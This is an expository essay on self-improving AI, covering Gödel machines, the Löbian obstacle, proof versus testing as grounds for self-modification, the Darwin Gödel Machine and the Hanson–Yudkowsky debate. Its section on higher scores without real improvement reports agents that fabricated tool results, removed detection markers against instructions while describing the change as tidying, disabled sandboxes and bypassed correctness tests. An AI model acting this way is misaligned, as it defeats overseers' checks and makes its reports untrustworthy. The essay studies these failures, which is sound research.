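3. **The switch repays its cost.** Suppose that installing the new routine takes 500,000 steps, including the wait until *t*₁. The machine recovers them after 168 calls. With 1,000 calls left, it finishes 2,490,000 steps sooner. With only 100 left, it would finish 201,000 steps later, and the target theorem would be false.
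4. **Finishing sooner is worth more.** This follows from the reward of 1/*t*, provided that the rewrite changes nothing else that affects the reward.

The machine doesn't have to calculate either expected utility, only prove which is higher. It can also ignore the steps it used to find the proof, since it can't get them back. If a Gödel machine used a billion steps to find a change that saves two million, it would still be right to make the change.

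This case is easy because the searcher is paused, so the machine has to predict only some ordinary arithmetic. If the search continues, the machine has to reason about what its own searcher, or a successor's, will prove and then do.

### Improvements that it misses

A Gödel machine does not make any improvement that it cannot prove, and there are always infinitely many such improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. One program improves on another if it scores 1 and the other scores 0.

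No procedure can eventually list every such improvement. If one could, we could find out whether any program *p* ever outputs 1 by running *p* while watching the list for a replacement of *p* by a program known to output 1. Either *p* would output 1 or the replacement would appear. But Rice's theorem rules out a method that settles this question for every program. A machine that relies on proofs can list everything it would ever accept by working through all possible proofs. If it missed only finitely many improvements, someone could add those by hand and complete the impossible list, so it must miss infinitely many.

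Schmidhuber was not troubled by limits of this kind. He argued that if no proof of an improvement exists, "humans cannot do much either", and that theorems about infinite classes of programs hardly matter to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. The second argument is good, since Moser and colleagues themselves show that a checker can reliably find improvements when the time per test and the number of candidates are both limited. The first is much weaker, because people often adopt useful changes without proof.

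### The cost of the search

The searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the technique's length. If the language has 50 instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10³⁴. A computer that runs a billion steps a second would need about six billion billion years to give it 20 steps. Schmidhuber's searcher is optimal only in the sense that it is slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, which here is about 10³⁴.

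His answer was that the machine can rewrite its searcher, so the slowness need not be permanent. But it still has to find the first rewrite with the original searcher, and he left open which ready-made theorems programmers should supply to get it started. Zhang, writing as a doctoral student at Toronto, objects that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating", because the searcher is the hard part and the solver is only a starting point.

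AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since 2003, so the computation required for the search is a less serious objection than it was then. Stating what the machine should prove is often harder. In the toy case, the benefit follows from a line of algebra and a count of steps, but nobody knows how to derive from axioms that a different training schedule will make a neural network better at chemistry.

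A Gödel machine starts with an exact description of its own code, hardware and purpose, which is more than Yudkowsky expected of a young seed AI. It could still never improve itself, because it has to work out what follows from that description.

### Axioms that are false

If the programmers forget that registers have a limited size, the axioms will describe a computer that can store any whole number. Those axioms are consistent, and from them the machine can prove that its two adding routines always agree. It will then install the faster one even for a job with enormous numbers. When *n* reaches 2³², the new routine will return about 2 billion where the old one returned about 9 billion billion. Schmidhuber's sample axiom for hardware makes an exception for overflow. But a real computer also has faults that no manual describes, and the outside world is much harder to describe than a processor.

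Schmidhuber suggested that a realistic machine should treat its hardware as error-prone and prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. This helps with known kinds of error, for which someone can state the odds, but not with errors that nobody thought to include.

The axioms can also misdescribe the goal. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites that improve a program's score on timed tests while making the program worse. A program that can solve ten tasks, but only after the time limit, scores 0. Each rewrite makes it fast enough at one more task to score a point, but unable to solve another. After five rewrites it scores 5 but can solve only five tasks. If the utility function is the timed score, each rewrite is a provable improvement.

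### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) addressed how to build the machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*. Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described the state of the work in an interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). He had written a system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and change its own code, its variables and its record of unfinished function calls. An ordinary desktop computer could interrupt itself to do this about 50 million times a second.

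Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but not the problem of proofs. Software for automated reasoning usually assumes that the thing it reasons about does not change, but a Gödel machine has to reason about a running program that includes the reasoning software itself. He was still working on how to describe the system's behaviour within the system, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also doubted that anyone could just start such a program and wait. He thought people might have to raise an AI much as they raise a child, testing and correcting it along the way.

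No one appears to have built a Gödel machine that improves itself in useful ways. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a proof that a certain self-improvement scheme for language models is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits its optimality theorem, but the scheme would also inherit the theorem's conditions. Most recent systems with Gödel in their names have relaxed the original requirement of a proof. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes several, including the Gödel Agent, which edits its code as it runs, and others that use evolutionary search. The best known, the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses benchmark tests in place of a proof, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out.

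### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb strengthened Gödel's result that a consistent system with basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. His theorem concerns sentences of the form "if this system proves *P*, then *P* is true". Anyone who relies on a system assumes that such sentences are true, but the system can prove one only if it can already prove *P*.

Suppose a system *S* proves "if *S* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Adding "*P* is false" to the axioms of *S* gives a second system, which can prove that *S* does not prove *P*. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "*P* is false" to *S* causes a contradiction exactly when *S* proves *P*. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the second system must therefore be inconsistent, which means that *S* proves *P*.

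In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that Löb's theorem creates a problem for an AI that acts only on proofs. Suppose the AI is considering whether to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and also acts only after proving an action safe. The original AI cannot check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will consider actions that the original has not. It must instead prove in general that the successor's actions will be safe, which requires proving that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the AI could prove this only if it could already prove that every possible action is safe, in which case it would not need to check anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

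Programmers might try to get around this obstacle by adding an axiom that whatever the system proves, with this axiom included, is true. The system would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this kind of trust goes wrong with a simple example they call the procrastination paradox. An AI wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that it can do nothing now, because its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. At the next moment it is in the same position and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. An AI with the ordinary axioms of mathematics does press the button, because the same obstacle that prevents good rewrites keeps it from completing this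 argument.

### How far the obstacle applies to the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the searcher twice as fast. The Löbian obstacle makes this much less obvious. A faster searcher will find proofs that the old one would never have reached, and the machine will rewrite itself because of them. The natural argument for allowing this is that any rewrite with a valid proof is an improvement, but the machine cannot prove this in general for proofs from its own axioms. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a Gödel machine cannot use this argument to justify becoming another Gödel machine with the same axioms.

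They found a second difficulty, in evaluating the option of continuing the search. To prove that switching is strictly better, the machine has to prove that continuing would not turn out better still. But it cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the search could prove anything, so it might happen to "prove" the value of the best possible rewrite and carry it out. This possibility is absurd, but because the machine cannot exclude it, it cannot show that its modest improvement beats waiting. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which requires only that switching be no worse, does not remove the problem, because the lucky rewrite could still be better.

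Some rewrites avoid both difficulties. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine can earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its solver begins with a very long set-up phase. The machine can prove that it should stop preparing and press the lever. This rewrite avoids the difficulties because nothing can beat the maximum reward, so the new program doesn't need to search for more proofs.

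The optimality theorem still holds, because it applies only once the machine has a proof. Fallenstein and Soares also show that one natural argument fails, which leaves open whether a cleverer one could succeed. However, the rewrites in doubt are those that produce a better rewriter, and these matter most for recursive self-improvement.

### Partial solutions

One way to trust a successor is to give it weaker axioms. Let T₀ be a standard system for mathematics, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the AI is down to T₀ and can't justify another in the same way. Programmers could start with a higher number, but the AI would still be able to prove less after every rewrite.

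Benja Fallenstein found a more promising arrangement, an infinite sequence of true systems in which each can trust the next, so an AI never runs out of systems to move to. The trust covers only statements that, roughly, would have a checkable counterexample if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" qualifies if the world is computable, because one could in principle simulate the world up to any moment and check. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how to extend this to an AI that maximizes a sum of future rewards, as long as later rewards count for progressively less. They did not manage to apply the method to Schmidhuber's design.

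Another approach replaces certainty with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next. Probabilistic reasoning does not solve every problem, since an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

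*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof required for each rewrite with statistical evidence that the new version does better on a chosen measure. It also limits the risk of a mistake over the whole series of rewrites. If the limit is 5%, for example, the machine could accept a 2.5% risk on the first rewrite and 1.25% on the second, halving it each time. Each rewrite therefore needs stronger evidence than the last, so the machine has to run more tests or miss more real improvements.

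## Proof, insight and testing as grounds for changing one's own code

A program that rewrites itself needs a rule for deciding which rewrites to keep. A Gödel machine requires a proof. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to rely mainly on insight, meaning a model of what each part of its mind is for and how the parts work together. Most systems that edit their own code today test each new version and keep the ones that score well.

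### A new way to search memory

Suppose an AI has a million memories, stored in the order it formed them. To recall something, it starts with the newest and reads backwards until it finds a match. This is slow, so the AI considers adding an index like the one at the back of a book. It would have to change three routines: the storing routine to enter each new memory in the index, the recall routine to look there first, and the forgetting routine to remove the entries for discarded memories.

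The old method also has a useful side effect that nobody wrote down. It starts with the newest memory, so it always returns the most recent match. If the AI wants to know where the keys are, it recalls where they were this morning rather than last year. The new index happens to list the oldest match first.

Proof begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. If the specification requires the new routine to return the same memory as the old one for every cue, the proof will fail, and the AI may discover the problem with the order. If it requires only that the memory match the cue, the faulty index passes with a valid proof. Requiring proof also rules out some good changes. A routine that is a hundred times faster but misses one memory in a thousand might be a good trade, but the AI can't prove this without axioms about what it will need to remember.

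An AI with insight into its own code would design its recall around how the results are used. If it knows that its planner treats the first match as the current state of the world, it will put the newest entries first before it runs anything. It can also compare designs it hasn't written yet. But its model of itself may be wrong. If it mistakenly believes that the planner checks the dates, it will confidently install an index that doesn't put the newest entries first. It will also reject a routine that works well if it can't understand why the routine works.

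Testing requires a score and enough trials, but no understanding. It can reveal faults nobody imagined, as long as they turn up in the tests. If the order of the memories matters for one question in a thousand, a test of 500 questions has a 61% chance of including none of them. Small improvements are also hard to detect. An agent that solves about half of 200 tasks will typically score 3.5 percentage points too high or too low by luck, enough to hide a real gain of two points.

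### Changes that only work together

If the AI alters one routine at a time and keeps only changes that raise its score, it will never build the index. If it changes the storing routine first, it does extra work for no benefit. If it changes the recall routine first, it looks in an empty index and remembers nothing. A random process could make all three changes at once, but if each has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of all three is one in a billion billion.

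Yudkowsky's case for intelligent design rests on changes of this kind, such as the change to the genetic code that evolution cannot make. In 2002 he described evolution as designing and testing without intelligence. He thought programmers could evolve small modules against clear measures of success, and that this was better than relying on an optimizing compiler. But he saw little reason to use unintelligent trial and error in a project to build an intelligence.

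Yudkowsky acknowledged that evolution is somewhat less limited than this suggests. Some genes control large structures, so a single mutation can have many coordinated effects. Biologists also know of harmless routes to complicated changes, such as gene duplication, where the spare copy is free to change while the original keeps its function. An AI could likewise build its index one step at a time if the unused entries did too little harm to affect its score. The value of insight therefore depends on how many useful changes have harmful intermediate steps. He gave good examples of such changes but did not estimate how many there are.

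### Invention joined to proof

A few years later, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) considered how an AI could combine insight with proof, using the verification of computer chips as his model. A chip of that time could have 155 million transistors, and its makers could not patch it after selling it. A program that searched for a proof of the whole design would fail because the number of possible steps grew exponentially. Human mathematicians could choose useful steps but made mistakes. So an engineer chose the next intermediate result, a theorem-proving program worked out the formal steps to it, and a simple checker confirmed them, which made a proof of ten billion steps as reliable as a proof of ten.

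Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might use both insight and proof when it modified its own code. In the memory example, the AI would use insight to come up with the idea of an index and a useful intermediate fact, that every stored memory has exactly one entry. It would then prove that storing, recalling and forgetting all preserve this fact.

He proposed this mainly to keep an AI's goals stable through a long series of rewrites. Very high reliability matters here because small risks add up. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goals, a thousand rewrites have a 63% chance of corrupting them at least once. Schmidhuber wanted proof that a rewrite was worthwhile, which is much harder to provide than proof that it leaves something important unchanged.

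### Systems that propose changes and test them

In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), an early attempt to have a language model improve the program that used it. They wrote a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model for several improved versions of another program and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved programs for a small set of tasks. Later improvers did better with GPT-4, often by adopting known search methods such as genetic algorithms. They got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5, so self-editing evidently helps only when the model proposing the edits is good enough.

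Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it work on a programming project. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them. The system then repeated these steps:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
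2. The parent read the logs of its own attempts at test problems and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The system tested the new agent on 10 problems, and on more if it did well.
5. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

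Part of such a gain could be luck, since the best of 80 noisy scores will be too high. If all 80 agents were no better than the first and each attempted 60 problems, the top score would be about 33%. But 50% is well above that, and the system retested the leading agents on up to 200 problems. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the system had not used, which solved 19% of the problems with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the improved code.

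The archive partly overcomes the difficulty with coordinated changes. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. Its early gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying version continued to improve. This is some of the most direct evidence for the feedback premise in a working system, because agents with better coding tools were better at improving those tools. The evidence is still limited, because one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and is expensive, so it is hard to repeat the comparison often enough to be sure of the result.

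The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, released later in 2025, does not rely on this assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, which is the agent and its descendants. It would favour an agent that scores 35% and has descendants averaging 50% over one that scores 40% and has descendants averaging 42%. With GPT-5, the system's best agent matched the best human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related test.

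Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) mostly improves programs other than itself. Engineers mark the parts of a program that it may change and write code to score the results, and Gemini models propose the edits. In one case it sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve thereby helped produce the models it uses, but a 1% saving is very weak feedback.

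| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Who supplied the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver program | The language model | The researchers, for each task |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | The language model, the archive and the rule for picking parents | The makers of two public benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of other programs | The scoring code | Engineers, for each problem |
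| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model and the search rule | The makers of public benchmarks |

Newer systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 successor by Zhang and others, can also change its own self-modification procedure, and that it made gains in several fields. Live-SWE-Agent, from late 2025, builds itself new tools while working on a problem, without a separate round of self-improvement.

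### Higher scores without real improvement

Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix a fault in their agents. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of a tool that it had never run. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. To detect this, the agent's software put special markers in the log whenever a real tool ran, so markers in the model's own writing showed that it was imitating a tool. Each agent attempted three problems and got a score of up to 2 for avoiding such imitations.

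One agent scored 1.67 through changes that did reduce the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, by removing the markers from its code despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", which sounds like ordinary tidying.

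It is hard to tell whether the model meant to cheat, and a system that selects by score will keep such a change either way. Eurisko's heuristic H59 had inflated its own worth in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. But they could not hide the markers, because the agent's own code had to write them.

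Other systems have also bypassed safeguards or tests. A small share of the improvers that STOP generated switched off the sandbox meant to contain their code. In February 2025, Sakana AI, which also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, announced a system that wrote much faster programs for graphics chips. The company later acknowledged that the system had found a way around the test for correct answers.

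Better self-understanding would not necessarily solve this. An agent that understood its logging code would know that removing the markers does not fix the fault, but it would also be better at finding such loopholes. Whether it used them would depend on whether it was trying to fix the fault or raise the score.

### What a language model understands about its edits

When a language model proposes the changes, the process is no longer blind. One proposal in the Darwin Gödel Machine was to edit a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file. The stated reason was that this would be safer, since overwriting can destroy unrelated code. Agents that made such changes rewrote the editing tool, its instructions and its tests together. Blind selection would be very unlikely to produce all these changes at once.

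The models seem much worse at predicting how an edit will affect their own performance. Two agents set out to give the editor finer control. One kept the old editing command, added options for changing individual lines or words, and scored 23.3%. The other replaced the command with one that swaps an exact passage for another, and scored 40.5%. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the agents started from different versions of the code and appear to have been tested on 60 and 200 problems respectively. Still, both designs look sensible, and the system had to test them to learn how well each worked.

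In the terms Yudkowsky used in 2002, the model has a manipulative binding to the editor, because it can decide what the editor should do and write code that does it. Its understanding of how the editor will affect its own work is not even reliably predictive, because that effect depends on weights the model doesn't understand. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that proof is impractical here because a testing tool that helps one agent may confuse another, depending on how its model was trained.

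Much of the insight probably comes from human programming. In October 2024, Anthropic published an editing tool for the same model that included a command with the same name as the successful one, `str_replace`. With that tool and a command line, a simple agent solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues used only part of the benchmark, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the climb from 20% to 50% seems to have been within the range human designers had already reached. The first agent was deliberately basic, which left much room for well-known improvements.

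The experiment with the fixed improver doesn't show a gain in self-understanding either. Both versions used the same unchanged language model, so the self-modifying agents had better tools but no deeper knowledge of their own thinking. A more direct test would be to have an agent forecast the score of each change before trying it. If its forecasts became more accurate as the agent improved, and it wasted fewer trials as a result, understanding would be contributing something that testing alone could not.

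### Proof is getting cheaper

In 2003 the difficulty of finding proofs was a major obstacle to a machine like Schmidhuber's. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how much that has changed. Together with Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, and the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

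The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude instead proved that a test program would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover the parts of the libraries that 239 tests exercise, and they assume that a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. The libraries may still contain other bugs.

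The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site OpenNET. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a small program checks every step. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

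The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because a checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again. The chip engineers Yudkowsky described worked in the same way, except that people chose the intermediate steps. Now a single AI system can often both choose the steps and write out the details.

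There are other examples besides Anthropic's libraries. In February 2026, Theorem reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another and verified the translation. This took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

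### Correct code and a smarter mind

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove, which depends on specifications and the models of the world behind them. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this claim, but they also credit work done entirely by AI. Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a Claude model translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into formal languages, and obtained 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. This is a modest case of an AI using formal methods to improve the software around AI models like itself. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but deny that the exercise showed that the remaining code was correct.

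Experiments support their view. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method that other researchers had published. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be. For these, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program would eventually stop, but not that it would give the right answer. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a written specification in the conditions they had to satisfy. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report such results, since the method never asked for those conditions.

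Every verified program in their own system had to refer to its specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 can be correctly proved to satisfy this specification, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. An AI under pressure to get its rewrites approved could exploit a weak specification much as the Darwin Gödel Machine exploited a weak score.

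People can write good specifications for many parts of a mind. For the memory index, "return the same memory as before in fewer steps" would be enough. Making proofs easier to produce should therefore help with Yudkowsky's first two epochs, in which an AI speeds up an algorithm or replaces it with another that has the same purpose. Anthropic could treat 123 libraries alike because "does not crash" means much the same for all of them.

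Nobody has a comparable specification for "makes the AI more intelligent". Requiring better results on each of a thousand tasks would turn a benchmark into a specification, with all the benchmark's gaps. The AI would also have to prove how it will perform on those tasks, which nobody knows how to do for a neural network. A proof could show that a new training program computes exactly what its designer intended without showing that the resulting model will be smarter.

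Proof may be more useful for protecting things that a rewrite should not change. An AI company could require proof that each new version of an agent still records every use of a tool. This requirement would have blocked the agent that removed its markers, regardless of its score. It is also closer to what Yudkowsky wanted from proof in 2006, though he hoped to protect an AI's goals, which are much harder to specify than a log. For changes meant to increase intelligence, an AI would still have to depend on tests, and on enough insight to choose what to test and to notice when a higher score doesn't reflect greater intelligence.

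## Whether knowledge is scarcer than good design

According to the bottleneck premise, the last major obstacle for a seed AI is understanding its own architecture. The economist Robin Hanson thinks architecture matters much less than this implies. In his view, a mind is powerful mainly because it knows a great deal, and that knowledge builds up through a huge number of small innovations. If he is right, an AI that understood its own design perfectly might gain very little from that understanding.

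Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether knowledge is scarcer than good design in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for a sudden, very fast takeoff). They called knowledge "content" and design "architecture". In a chess program, the method for searching through moves is architecture, and the library of openings is content. A person's content includes both facts and skills, such as felling a tree or running a research team.

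### Hanson's case for content

Hanson asked his readers what would persuade them to invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that has found a set of tools especially good at improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improved tools to itself and use them to make still better ones until it can dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools, but the resulting bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why a mind that improves itself in private should be any more plausible than UberTool.

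The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the future of computing better than almost anyone. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use them.

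Robin Hanson expected insights in AI to follow something like a power law, with a few large ones and many small ones. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, he wrote that high-level architecture had "only mattered modestly" in sixty years of AI research.

Hanson also admired Cyc, the database that Lenat started after Eurisko. Lenat's staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand as statements that link symbols. For example, one statement might link the symbol for Bob to the symbol for engineer through the relation "works as". An inference engine could combine this with a statement that engineers have technical training and conclude that Bob has some. Hanson concluded from Lenat's work that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and thought AIs would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary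 human writing.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He applied a test that exposes empty symbols, such as "hamburger", by renaming them. Deep Blue would play chess just as well after its symbols were renamed. Cyc might still understand "four", since it could perhaps count, but he called the rest "bogus".

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. It grew to 25 million statements, and language models surpassed it at nearly everything without using it. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format. But Cyc's failure is a failure of one way to acquire content. The systems that overtook it contain far more knowledge, learned from ordinary writing, which Hanson had expected to be harder to use.

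### Trade between AIs

If AIs can copy or buy improvements from thousands of others, each one gains relatively little from studying itself. Hanson expected this kind of sharing. He agreed that AI would make growth extremely fast, but thought the whole economy would speed up together, with no single AI far ahead of the rest.

Yudkowsky expected each AI's improvements to stay with that AI. The designs he saw at AI conferences had so little in common that he could hardly imagine them trading knowledge. He thought even two AIs with the same design would find it difficult. If both see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". He thought an AI would find it just as hard to sell an improvement in its source code to an AI with different code. Hanson replied that new technologies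 usually vary widely at first, as when some cars ran on steam, and that sharing gets easier once everyone settles on similar designs.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, clearly favors Hanson on this point. Most leading AI systems now use one design, the transformer, so a better transformer can help with text, speech and images. Researchers can also combine some networks by averaging their weights.

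The verdict seems a little too generous. Averaging generally works only for networks that shared the early part of their training. Language models that different companies trained from scratch have no shared internal representation, so a fact can't simply be copied from one to another. One model can be trained on another's written answers, but people also share knowledge through writing. Companies have also become more secretive. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture.

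### Chimpanzees, insights and recursion

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the importance of architecture was the difference between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to accumulate knowledge, but only humans have the kind of brain that can accumulate it on a large scale. Hanson answered that if someone gave a group of people better brains and left them in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has a vast stock of knowledge that they would lack.

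Good design and knowledge both seem necessary, because a chimpanzee can't use a library and a genius who has never had access to a library can't build a rocket.

Research on culture has since given Hanson's side more support. *Limits to Learning* draws on Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* to argue that data fundamentally limits intelligence of any kind. Henrich describes tests in which two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning by watching someone. This suggests that the gap between humans and chimpanzees overstates how impressive a single human is. But the ability to learn from others also depends on the design of the brain, as Yudkowsky has pointed out.

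The comparison has a more serious weakness as support for the bottleneck premise. Evolution gave humans better brains without any human having to understand them, so the comparison is good evidence that design matters, but not that a mind has to understand its own design.

Yudkowsky also disagreed about how many insights AI still needed. He guessed that it would take about ten to get from below human level to above it, and possibly only one or two important ones. A single insight can matter this much if it makes many other problems easier. For example, place-value notation, in which the 3 in 36 means thirty, gives children a short procedure for multiplying any two numbers, and it made much of later mathematics easier to discover. If insights about thinking are similar, an AI that finds one will find the next sooner. Hanson agreed that some insights are large but thought powerful architectural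 ones were "quite rare".

Yudkowsky's third reply was that recursion is a break with all past growth, a claim that rests on the difference between weak and strong self-improvement. In 2013 he pointed out that farming, science and computers made people far more productive without improving their brains, so he thought economic history was a poor guide to how fast an AI would grow. In a post entitled "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", he explained Engelbart's failure the same way, since a mouse doesn't improve its user's brain. Hanson wrote that he didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

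Recursion is a good reason to distrust the old trends, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about content. If an AI rewrites itself to read ten times as fast, it will finish the world's medical journals sooner, but it still won't learn from them the side effects of a drug that nobody has tried.

### Chollet's argument from environment and culture

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, took the objection further in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. Improving only the brain would therefore achieve little, much as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't by itself make a factory produce more. As evidence, he said that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally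 high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. He also argued that it will take a whole civilization to create superhuman AI, so he saw no reason to think that such an AI could create a better one by itself.

Yudkowsky replied point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He repeatedly asked why the same arguments wouldn't prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees, which also depend on their bodies and surroundings. He thought exceptional people reveal little about the limits of intelligence, since all human brains share nearly the same design. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too few for evolution to favour the combination, so even Einstein could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack.

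Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the flips of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of landing heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule adjusts to any bias, and if the coin turns out to be fair, its predictions are only slightly worse than if it had assumed so from the start. A person is a more general learner, because people can also detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule misses. Both kinds of learning work only because the past is connected with the future in our universe.

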